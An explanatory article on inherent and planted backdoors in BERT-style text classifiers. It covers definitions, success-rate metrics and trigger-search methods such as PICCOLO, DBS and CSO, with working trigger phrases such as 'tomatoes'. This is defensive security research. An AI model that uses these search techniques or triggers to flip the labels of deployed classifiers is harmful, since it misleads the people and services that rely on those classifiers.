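# Pre-existing backdoors in text classifiers downloaded from model hubs

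## What counts as a pre-existing backdoor in a text classifier

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Common uses include sorting film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and legitimate mail, and news stories into topics. Some classifiers have a backdoor, a weakness that makes them give one particular label to almost any input when a certain short, fixed sequence of words is added to it. The word sequence is called the trigger, and the label is called the target label. A backdoor is pre-existing if it is already in the model when someone downloads it, whether or not anyone put it there.

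An inherent backdoor is a trigger that works on a model whose makers trained it in the ordinary way on clean data. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 publicly shared models, 40 that label images and 14 that label text, and found at least one such backdoor in every model. An earlier version of the same work, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), uses the term "natural backdoor" instead.

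### From a review to a label

In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues trace how a typical classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, processes the sentence "She has poor judgements", which might appear in a film review. A component called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits "judgements" into "judgement" and "s", and adds a special classifier token at the front. It also replaces each token with a number, so the four-word sentence becomes the six numbers 102, 1153, 1144, 2869, 21261 and 1116.

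Each number points to a row in a table of about 30,000 rows. The row holds the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The six embeddings, along with information about the order of the tokens, go into the transformer, the main body of the model. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions, and it outputs a new list of 768 numbers for each token that reflects the token's context as well as its meaning. The list at the classifier token's position summarizes the whole sentence. A small final network turns that summary into a score for each label, and here "negative" gets the highest score.

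Any word that a stranger adds to the review goes through the same mixing, so it can change the summary, and therefore the label, from any position in the text.

The transformer usually begins as a base model, a general language model such as BERT trained on large amounts of text but no sentiment labels. To make a classifier, a developer attaches the final network and trains the whole model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The result is a pretrained classifier. Much of the literature uses "pretrained model" only for the base model, but Tao and colleagues use it for finished classifiers. Their 14 text models were all those available for three datasets in a popular GitHub repository. Five classify long film reviews from IMDB, five classify short ones from Rotten Tomatoes, and four sort AG News stories into four topics.

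Developers share both kinds of model on model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload or download a trained model. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), developers who use models of program code usually take one from a public repository, fine-tune it for a task and build it into an application. Someone who downloads a finished sentiment classifier can skip the fine-tuning, or can fine-tune the classifier again on their own data. A trigger that works "before fine-tuning" works on the classifier as downloaded, before any second round of fine-tuning.

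It matters whether a trigger belongs to the base model or to the classifier built from it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched base models for triggers. The triggers they found also worked on prompt-based classifiers, which label a text by having the language model fill in a blank, but not on classifiers fine-tuned in the conventional way. Finding triggers in BERT, or finding none, is therefore poor evidence about a sentiment classifier built from it.

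### A trigger that nobody planted

The simplest trigger that Tao and colleagues report is the word "tomatoes". Inserting it after the phrase "mood piece" in an IMDB review that calls a film "just so beautiful, in every sense" changes the classifier's label from positive to negative. They report that the same word causes 90% of test samples to be misclassified on both IMDB (25,000 reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (1,066). In the opposite direction, adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" to the start of a review that complains of a "clumsy cliché" changes its label from negative to positive.

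The paper compares these with two planted backdoors, from models that the organisers of a detection competition had tampered with. One model responds to "Harry Potter and the Philosophers Stone", the other to "Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix". Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the trigger first and then makes the model respond to it, for instance by adding mislabelled examples to the training data or by altering the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. With an inherent backdoor, the model is trained normally, and someone then searches for words to which it happens to respond. The two kinds look alike to a person who only submits reviews, since in both cases a few fixed words decide the label.

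### Four conditions, and a word count

Tao and colleagues therefore wrote a definition that leaves origin out. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

- **Functionality.** The model is accurate on ordinary inputs. A classifier that fails everywhere has no backdoor, only bad labels.
- **Exploitability.** Adding the trigger makes the model give the target label.
- **Uniformity.** One and the same trigger works on most of the inputs under attack.
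- **Stable human perception.** A person would give the text the same label with the trigger as without it.

The formal version needs a little notation. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label. Let $g$ be the operation that adds the trigger, $y_v$ the victim class (the one whose inputs the attacker wants to move) and $y_t$ the target label. $L$ is a loss, a number that is near zero when the model puts high probability on the desired label and grows as that probability falls. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. Functionality then requires

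$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big] \le \eta ,$$

and a single inequality covers exploitability and uniformity together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\big[L(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\big] \le \tau .$$

The average runs over texts of the victim class, and $g$ is the same for all of them, which is where uniformity comes in. For human perception the definition imagines a function $f^{(h)}$ that labels texts as a person would:

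$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma .$$

The definition requires the thresholds $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ to be "small" but gives no values. Suppose a trigger moves 95 out of 100 texts to the desired label with near certainty, but leaves the other five with a probability of 0.001 on that label. The average loss is then about 0.35 under the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability on the desired label), and the definition doesn't settle whether that is small. In their experiments, Tao and colleagues report the share of texts that end up with the target label, which is easier to interpret and less sensitive to a few texts on which the trigger fails.

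Nobody can compute $f^{(h)}$, so the definition also has a practical form. It keeps the conditions on accuracy and exploitability and replaces human judgement with a limit on how much the trigger changes the input:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta .$$

Here $h$ maps the input into a space suited to the kind of change, and $\Phi$ measures distance there. For an image filter, this is a space of visual styles. For inserted words, $g$ places a word sequence $\delta$ in the text and $\Phi$ counts the inserted words. This count is the trigger size, and the condition limits it to at most $\beta$. In general, the study accepts an inherent trigger only if it is no larger than comparable planted ones, and its text triggers have at most ten words.

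Under the definition, people may notice the trigger, as they would "tomatoes" in the middle of a film review, as long as it doesn't change their verdict on the text. Limiting the trigger's length is only a rough way to ensure this, because a single word such as "terrible" can express a judgment. The trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing" consists entirely of praise. A reader would very probably still take the review it was added to as negative, because the rest of the sentence is so clear, but in a five-word review, three words of praise might well change the reader's verdict.

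A universal trigger is meant to move inputs of every class to the target label, and a label-specific trigger only those of one victim class. On AG News, for example, a universal trigger might send stories of all kinds to "business", while a label-specific trigger might do so only for sports stories. The two types are the same for film reviews labelled only positive or negative, because moving everything to negative just means moving the positive reviews, so Tao and colleagues do not separate them on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes.

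### What the attacker needs

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, is modest. The attacker has the classifier's weights, which anyone can download from the hub, and a small number of sample inputs. In the experiments, 40 reviews were enough for a search on either film dataset, and 80 stories were enough on AG News. The attacker must also be able to put words into a text that the classifier will later label, which for a review site means being able to write a review. The attacker does not need access to the training data or the training process. In the planted backdoors that Liu and colleagues consider, the attacker instead controls the whole training process, publishes the tampered model and waits for others to download it.

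Checking who uploaded a model gives some protection against tampering, but none against someone who searches an untampered model for triggers. A backdoor can also cause errors without an attacker because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an innocent user's text may happen to contain a trigger. The word "tomatoes" could easily appear in a review of a film about a vegetable garden, while "compelling refreshing refreshing" is unlikely to appear by accident.

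### Adversarial triggers under another name

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model err. In the basic form of the attack, the attacker searches for changes that flip the label of one review, and has to start again for the next. The uniformity condition rules out such attacks.

It does not rule out universal ones. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for word sequences that produce a chosen prediction when placed before or after any input from a dataset. In their notation $\mathbf{t}$ is the text, $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ the trigger and $\tilde{y}$ the target label, and the search solves

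$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big].$$

Wallace and colleagues minimize this quantity, which also appears in the exploitability condition, while Tao and colleagues ask whether it can fall below a threshold. The results also look similar. On short film reviews, the 2019 search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. A trigger for making the classifier label negative reviews as positive was "comedy comedy blutarsky". Wallace and colleagues also noted that such triggers are a security concern because once someone has found one, anyone can use it without access to the model.

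Tao and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which they say have no specific target label, change only the raw input and stay within a tight limit on the size of each change. That description fits the original attack on images, which covers the whole picture with a faint layer of noise, but not the triggers of Wallace and colleagues, which have a target label and consist of plainly visible words. The broader definition is useful for other kinds of change, such as rewriting a sentence in a different style, but on text the study tested only inserted words. For inserted words, an inherent backdoor and a universal adversarial trigger are mathematically the same. In practice, one difference is that Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search, to avoid obvious results such as "amazing" making a review look positive.

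### Is "backdoor" the right word?

Several definitions reserve the word "backdoor" for something planted deliberately, and weaknesses that nobody planted already have other names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *backdoor pattern* as a change to an input that sets off behaviour in a model after a poisoning attack on it, so the term does not apply without an attack. Usage in software security is just as strict. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, defines a backdoor as "an intentional construct" and distinguishes it from an accidental vulnerability. Xu and colleagues, who worked with both kinds of trigger in one paper, called the planted ones backdoor triggers and the ones they merely found adversarial triggers.

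A person who plants a backdoor can keep others from using it. In the construction of *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), only someone with a secret key can exploit the backdoor, whereas anyone can exploit naturally occurring adversarial examples. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) regard the usual planted backdoor as a weaker form of universal perturbation, because the attacker has to change the model as well as the input to get much the same effect. A universal perturbation works on an unmodified model. Planting does have some advantages, such as much smaller triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that most of the backdoor literature doesn't acknowledge the connection between backdoors and universal perturbations.

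*CEPA* (2024), a paper on detecting planted backdoors, counts universal perturbations as a kind of "natural" or "intrinsic" backdoor. Tao and colleagues draw an analogy with software, where a flaw counts as a vulnerability whether it was planted or accidental. The analogy is sound, but it supports the word "vulnerability" rather than "backdoor", which software security reserves for deliberate flaws. Chen and colleagues make a more substantial argument. They argue that a universal perturbation is an artefact of optimisation, whereas a natural backdoor reflects a correlation in the training data that the model has learned as a shortcut, and the search only reveals it. If so, the two have different causes even when they take the same form. But Chen and colleagues also find their triggers by optimisation, so distinguishing the two requires evidence about the training data as well as the search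 result.

The term "pre-existing backdoor" remains in use, and it does little harm as long as readers don't take it as an accusation. Finding a trigger in a downloaded classifier is not evidence that the uploader tampered with it.

### Counting successes

The standard measure of a trigger's strength is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs that receive the target label after the tester adds the trigger. The rate depends on which inputs the tester counts. *BITE* (2022), a paper on planting backdoors in text models, counts only test inputs whose correct label is not the target label, and the formula in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) does the same. Tao and colleagues count the whole test set for universal triggers and the victim class for label-specific ones.

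For example, a classifier might correctly label 90% of 500 positive reviews and 90% of 500 negative ones. If the target label is "negative", a trigger that changes no labels would leave 450 negative reviews and 50 misclassified positive ones with that label. A working trigger might get 400 of the positive reviews and 490 of the negative ones labelled "negative".

| | ASR over all 1,000 reviews | ASR over the 500 positive reviews |
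|---|---|---|
| Useless trigger | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 50 of 500 = 10% |
| Working trigger | 890 of 1,000 = 89% | 400 of 500 = 80% |

The useless trigger scores 50% in the first column because half the reviews were already negative. Tao and colleagues make a similar point about their image models, which have ten classes, so random guessing would score 10% and an ASR of 50% is well above chance. Random guessing would score 50% with two balanced classes and 25% with the four topics of AG News.

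A reader can convert one figure into a bound on the other. If a share $p$ of the test set already belongs to the target class, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{other classes}} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} - p}{1-p}.$$

IMDB's test set is half positive and half negative. If the 90% for "tomatoes" is a share of all the reviews, as the study's definition of ASR implies, then the classifier labeled at least 80% of the positive reviews negative. That is still a serious failure for one word to cause. The gap is larger at lower ASRs. An ASR of 80% over all reviews guarantees only that the classifier mislabeled at least 60% of the positive ones.

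A classifier's ordinary mistakes count towards the attack success rate (ASR), so the rate is above zero without a trigger even when inputs from the target class are excluded. The model that Wallace and colleagues attacked misclassified 13.8% of positive reviews without a trigger and 70.9% with "zoning tapping fiennes" in front, so the trigger added about 57 percentage points. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the same problem for planted backdoors. It compares the ASR on a poisoned model with the ASR on a model trained only on clean data, and finds that the first figure alone sometimes greatly overstates the effect of the poisoning.

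An inherent backdoor cannot be measured by comparison with a clean model, because the model under test is itself the clean one. The nearest equivalent is to insert the same number of unoptimised control words in the same place and measure how many labels change. Any ten extra words in a one-sentence review may well change the label, so the effect of the trigger's particular words is only the difference between how many labels the trigger changes and how many the control words change.

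## Searching a classifier for trigger words

The usual way to find a trigger such as "tomatoes" is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to work backwards from the label an attacker wants to the words that produce it. Researchers first used it on image classifiers to reconstruct planted triggers. It also works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Such a model has no original trigger to reconstruct, so any short word sequence that moves enough texts to the target label counts as a success.

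### The steps of a search

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a few words can make a classifier label positive reviews as negative. The search goes like this:

1. Choose the target label, here "negative".
2. Collect a few dozen ordinary positive reviews.
3. Insert a fixed number of unknown words, perhaps three, at the same place in every review.
4. Adjust the unknown words over many rounds so that the average loss towards "negative" falls.
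5. Convert the result into real words, if it does not already consist of them.
6. Insert those words into reviews that played no part in the search, and count how many come out as "negative".

The fourth step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i \oplus \delta),\, y_t\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the sample reviews, $\delta$ is the word sequence and $\oplus$ inserts it. This is the exploitability condition again, with a small sample in place of the whole victim class.

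A tester can search for a one-token trigger by trying every token. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so trying each on 40 reviews takes about 1.2 million classifications, which one graphics card can manage. Trying every two-token sequence takes about 37 billion. A third token multiplies that by another 30,522, so for triggers of three or more tokens the tester needs some guidance about which words to try.

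### Why a good embedding may not be a word

When searching for a trigger in an image, the optimiser uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. It adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. This procedure fails for text at the embedding table, where the model looks up each token's embedding by its row number. Row numbers are whole numbers, so the optimiser can't change one slightly and measure the effect on the loss.

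Embeddings are made of ordinary numbers, so a tester could insert an unknown embedding and optimise it. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tampered model from the TrojAI detection competition, in which the planted trigger is "immensity". Their optimised embedding flipped all 20 sample sentences, but the trigger word nearest to it, "lankan", had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 0.25. The embedding itself is useless to an attacker, who can only type words into a review.

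Real tokens occupy only a tiny fraction of the space of possible embeddings. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that a model trains only on those points, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. An optimiser that can search the whole space will find embeddings with very low loss in both clean and tampered models.

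### Swapping one word at a time

Wallace and colleagues deal with this by never leaving the vocabulary. Their search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the", adds it to a batch of reviews and computes the gradient at each of the three embeddings. The gradient then serves to estimate what would happen if a different word took one of the positions. If the current word has the embedding $\mathbf{e}$ and a candidate has $\mathbf{e}'$, the estimated change in the loss is

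$$(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L .$$

In a simplified example where embeddings have just two numbers, the current word is at (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1). A candidate replacement at (1, 2) scores 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, so it is predicted to lower the loss by 1.5. A candidate at (2, 0.5) scores +0.5, so it is predicted to raise the loss. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once.

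The estimate is a linear approximation around the current word, so it is reliable only over short distances, and words can lie far apart. The search therefore uses it only to make a shortlist. For film reviews, it takes the 20 best-scoring candidates for a position, runs each through the model, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and moves on to the next position. Wallace and colleagues found that a longer shortlist greatly improved the results. Beam search, which keeps several partial triggers instead of one, made little or no difference for classifiers but helped considerably on question answering.

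### A probability for every word

PICCOLO, the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the table lookup with multiplication. It represents an unknown word as a list of about 7,000 probabilities, each the probability that the unknown word is a particular word in a dictionary of common English words. Multiplying the list by the table of embeddings gives a weighted average of the words' embeddings. For a known word, the list contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so the multiplication gives the same result as the lookup. The optimiser can search for an unknown word by gradually shifting probability from one candidate to another.

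PICCOLO searches over whole words because a search over tokens tends to produce fragments. One model's trigger word, "immensity", consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues ran an earlier token-level method, GBDA, on that model, it found "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word and had an ASR of 0.7, against 1.0 for the real trigger. PICCOLO changes all the tokens of a word together. The longest words in its dictionary have seven tokens, so every word gets seven slots, and a meaningless padding token fills any unused slots.

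Each probability has to stay between 0 and 1. PICCOLO therefore optimises an unrestricted number $z$ and converts it by

$$x = \frac{\tanh(z)+1}{2},$$

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A $z$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a $z$ of 2 gives 0.98. The probabilities for one unknown word should also add up to 1, but Liu and colleagues found that enforcing this in every round kept the real trigger words from reaching high values. PICCOLO lets the numbers drift and rescales them only every 30 rounds, in a run of 100. On a tampered model with "immune" among its trigger words, that word stood out with the delayed rescaling and not without it.

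PICCOLO then turns the probabilities from the run into a trigger. For each of two unknown words, it takes the ten most likely candidates (20 for GPT models) and tries them singly and in pairs on the sample texts. Tanh and delayed rescaling seem to help. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a more standard technique, the share of models that PICCOLO correctly classed as tampered or clean fell from 91% to 78%.

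### Lowering the temperature

The method of Shen and colleagues, known as DBS for "dynamic bound-scaling", also inserts mixtures, but it mixes all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and controls how sharp the mixture is. Every token $j$ has a score $w_{ij}$ for position $i$ of the trigger, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)} .$$

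The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. $\lambda$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token's weight is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.25, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 8, 4 and 0, and the first token's weight rises to about 0.98.

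| Temperature | Weight of token with score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature such as 2, the loss changes smoothly and the search makes progress, but towards blends of tokens that no one can type. At 0.25, the mixture is close to a real token, but a token with almost no weight has almost no influence on the gradient, so the optimiser gets little information about whether it would be better than the token that currently has the most weight. Shen and colleagues found that a search started at a low temperature settles on valid tokens with poor attack success rates.

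DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the search proceeds. At regular intervals, it checks whether the loss is below a set bound. If it is, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same place. If not, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search can leave the dead end and try other tokens. For example, a run that has cooled to 0.25 and then fails the check would go back up to 1.25. DBS records a trigger only when each position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

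Shen and colleagues tested DBS with each part removed in turn, using 20 tampered and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. Without the falling temperature, only 56% to 58% of the models that DBS flagged were tampered, because it found low-loss blends in clean models too. Without the rollback, it missed a further 15% of the tampered models on every task.

In the same paper, DBS also does better than the search by Wallace and colleagues, correctly classifying 95% of one set of sentiment models as tampered with or clean, compared with 85% for the older search. The true gap is probably smaller, because Shen and colleagues gave the older search a shortlist of only one candidate per position, and the 2019 experiments had shown how much a longer list helps.

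### Using these tools on clean models

PICCOLO and DBS were designed to detect tampering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests of PICCOLO on 3,839 models and of DBS on about 1,700. The task in every test was to identify the models with a planted backdoor. Both tools also have a way to ignore triggers that arise naturally. PICCOLO's loss has an optional term that penalises words that also fool a second, clean model, and on sentiment models DBS uses a clean model in a similar way to keep the words neutral. Someone looking for inherent backdoors would want to switch this feature off, because they are looking for words that fool two clean models trained on similar reviews.

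Tao and colleagues ran PICCOLO and DBS on their 14 public classifiers, starting each search from random words at a fixed position in the text. DBS returned ten words every time, so only the PICCOLO runs can show how few words are enough.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has gone back to searching real tokens directly, without gradients. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) rank each token individually by how well it works as a trigger and keep the best 20. They then add a second token to each, in both orders, keep the best 20 pairs, and extend these to three tokens in the same way. They tested the method on ten small language models fine-tuned to classify reviews, five of which they had tampered with so that "Tell me seriously" produced the label "positive". In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens.

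The difficulty was to get it there. The same group's 2026 paper, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, shows what a plain ranking looks like. The researchers scored a candidate trigger $z$ for target label $t$ by

$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big[\,p(\text{correct label}) - p(t)\,\big]$$

over texts from the other classes with $z$ added. The score is near 1 if the model confidently keeps the correct label, and near −1 if it confidently switches. In a clean model, the best tokens for "positive" included "loves", "masterpiece" and "captivating", and the best for "negative" included "awful" and "tedious". In a tampered model, sentiment words filled the top of the list as well, and "seriously" came 830th.

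One remedy is a blacklist of words that express an opinion, as Wallace and colleagues used. But a list long enough to be useful may remove the trigger too. The tampered model gave "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 98% of being positive, so any rule that excludes strongly positive tokens would probably exclude it. The 2026 method, CSO, adds a penalty instead:

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x{+}z)-\phi(x),\;\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

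Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers that the model computes at some internal layer, $x$ is a text from another class, and $x'$ is a genuine text from the target class. The first difference is the direction in which the trigger moves $x$ inside the model, and the second is the direction from $x$ towards genuine members of the target class. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A word such as "masterpiece" should move a review towards genuinely positive reviews, and so incur a large penalty.

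The search minimises $M_t + \lambda C_t$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty weight and is unrelated to temperature. The token "Effective" had $M = 0.241$ and $C = 0.327$, which gives 16.6 with $\lambda = 50$. "Seriously" had $M = 0.798$ and $C = 0.100$, which gives 5.8. "Effective" dropped from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

Li and colleagues then compared search methods on ten larger models, each with 4 billion parameters, that they had trained to sort questions into seven topics. Every model had the same three-token trigger, which made 30 tokens to recover, counted across the models. In one version they planted the trigger with mislabelled training texts, and in the other with correctly labelled ones. They measured running times separately, on a smaller model.

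| Search | Tokens recovered of 30, mislabelled texts | Tokens recovered of 30, correctly labelled texts | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, over real tokens | 30 | 25 | 1,400 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 0 | 8 | 75 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| DBS | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The method is much better at finding planted triggers, but it takes nearly a full day of computing per model. Its penalty demotes any word that pushes a text in the natural direction of a class, and many inherent triggers probably do this. It would clearly demote "compelling refreshing refreshing". When Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in ten models, CSO flagged none of them. For inherent backdoors, the method looks most useful to a tester who wants only triggers made of neutral words.

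*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to text-generating models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline method. Both methods recovered the single-token trigger "seriously" every time, which fits the general pattern that one token is easier to find than three.

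*BadLLM-TG* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose triggers, gives it the classifier's loss as feedback and has it try again. Because the model proposes ordinary text, this method avoids the problem of embeddings that match no word. In the worked example, it found the planted trigger "cf" in a dialogue of 3,607 tokens, using far less computation than CSO. But "cf" is a single short token, and a multi-word trigger would be a much harder test.

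### Settings that change the result

A tester has to make several choices before any of these searches can start, and each can produce a misleading answer.

**Trigger size.** Longer triggers work better. Wallace and colleagues found that adding a one-word trigger to the front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. A search limited to one word may therefore miss a serious weakness, while a search for ten words will succeed on almost any model. Liu and colleagues note that it is easy to find a long sequence that flips every sample sentence even in a clean sentiment model. On images, an optimiser can start with a large trigger and gradually shrink it, but a word can't be removed gradually, so a tester has to run separate searches for one word, two words and so on to find the smallest trigger. Trigger length also depends on whether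 the tester counts words or tokens. DBS's ten positions hold tokens, and "immensity" would fill three of them.

A trigger that works at the start of a text may fail at the end. When Wallace and colleagues moved four triggers for a question-answering model from the start of the passage to the end, one trigger's success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%, but another's fell from 39.4% to 13.9%. PICCOLO runs its search twice, first with the unknown words at the start of the text and then with them at the end. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so if the software cuts off the rest of a long review, a trigger at the end never reaches the model, and the model will seem safe after the search.

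Some target labels are much easier to reach than others. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. The best single words they found for attacking contradiction pairs lowered accuracy by only about 10 to 20 percentage points. A four-topic dataset such as AG News requires four universal searches and twelve label-specific ones. Tao and colleagues picked one target and one pair of classes at random, so their results give little indication of how many other weaknesses each AG News model has.

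Only new texts can give a fair estimate of how often a trigger found by search works. Suppose a trigger moves all 40 sample reviews to the target label. If someone had proposed it before the test, the tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate was above 93%. That calculation doesn't hold here, because the search chose the trigger from trillions of possibilities for working on these 40 reviews, so some of its success is luck. Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and measured success on the separate test set where they had access to it.

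A search can get stuck, and starting again from different words may help. Wallace and colleagues found that restarts on their classifiers all ended with a similar loss, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well. But restarts also make it more likely that the best trigger scored well partly by chance on the texts used to choose it. A tester who runs 50 searches and reports the best trigger should choose it on one set of new texts and measure it on another.

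No search can find a word outside its dictionary. Liu and colleagues planted triggers from a 14,000-word list, using only words missing from PICCOLO's usual 7,000. PICCOLO caught 58% of these models with its usual dictionary and 83% with the longer one. They stopped at 21,000 words because their graphics card ran out of memory. If the vocabulary is too broad, the search returns words like "awful", which affect the classifier's output even without a backdoor. Blacklisting such words only partly solves this. In the 2025 experiments of Li and colleagues, the blacklist missed some positive foreign words, and lowering the cut-off for "positive" tokens from 0.80 to 0.65 raised the number excluded from 3,088 to 10,148.

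### When a search finds nothing

Anyone with the model can confirm a suspected trigger by testing it on new texts. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no trigger, because the search may have missed it. Researchers can measure how often a search misses by planting a trigger and then looking for it.

In one such measurement, shown in the table above, three well-known methods all missed a planted phrase that worked at least 95% of the time, recovering almost none of its tokens. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because a search that returned a different but equally effective phrase would score zero, even though it would be a success for someone looking for inherent backdoors.

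Liu and colleagues describe a TrojAI model on which this kind of search failed. The planted trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high attack success rate, so a search that builds up a trigger one word at a time had no early results to guide it. Three of the words, "discern belief commentator", worked together, but PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th, and trying every ordered combination of three words from the top 330 would mean testing about 36 million triggers. Beam search also failed, because "discern" scored too low on its own to survive the first round. PICCOLO also missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence.

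DBS's rollback depends on recognising a bad result, which is harder with inherent triggers. If a model has a planted trigger, its training has driven the loss on that trigger close to zero, so Shen and colleagues can treat any result with a larger loss as a dead end and keep looking. A clean model has had no such training. Its best three-word trigger might have a moderate loss and still change the classification of 80% of reviews, so when the search stops at a moderate loss, the tester cannot tell whether a better trigger exists.

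When a search finds no trigger in a classifier, a tester can learn more from that result by checking whether the search finds a known trigger. Li and colleagues fine-tune copies of the model under test, plant the trigger "nb cf" in some of them, and use the copies to choose CSO's settings. The same copies could serve as a control. Finding no trigger in the original model means very little unless the search can find "nb cf" in the copies that contain it. Even a search that passes this check could miss an accidental trigger, which is probably harder to find than a deliberately planted one.

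Only an exhaustive search can rule out triggers, and it is practical only for the shortest ones. A tester who tries each of the 30,522 BERT tokens at the front of 1,000 reviews learns the highest success rate that any single token reaches on those reviews at that position. Testing every two-token sequence the same way would take more than 900 billion classifications.

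## How many trigger words it takes, by architecture and dataset

Tao and colleagues report that ten words or fewer were enough to control each of the 14 text classifiers they searched, and that one classifier needed only a single word. Their experiment is the main evidence on how short an inherent trigger can be. But they designed it to test whether such triggers exist, so it gives only a rough idea of how success depends on the number of words.

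### The classifiers and the searches

All 14 classifiers come from TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking text classifiers, which includes a collection of trained models. They use five architectures, or model designs, which date from 2018 and 2019. BERT is the oldest. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was trained for longer on more text. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it compact. The weights of TextAttack's ALBERT classifier for IMDB, *albert-base-v2-imdb*, take up 46.7 megabytes. XLNet was trained to predict the words of a sentence in many orders.

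The collection has one classifier of each architecture for IMDB, the same set for Rotten Tomatoes, and the same set without XLNet for AG News. For each dataset, it also has an LSTM (which reads a text word by word) and a CNN (which looks at short runs of words), both older designs. Tao and colleagues write that they downloaded all the available models, but their results omit these six older ones, so by "all" they mean all the transformers.

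The ALBERT classifier for IMDB dates from about 2020, and TextAttack last updated its BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for the three datasets in May 2021, the year before the study's first version.

For each dataset, Tao and colleagues picked one random target label, plus one random pair of classes for AG News. They gave each search 40 sample texts, or 80 for PICCOLO on AG News. They then measured each trigger on the whole test set, which has 25,000 reviews for IMDB, 1,066 for Rotten Tomatoes and 7,600 stories for AG News. These sets are large enough that the choice of test texts has little effect on the measured rates. Even on Rotten Tomatoes, the smallest set, the margin of error on a rate of 94% is about 1.4 percentage points.

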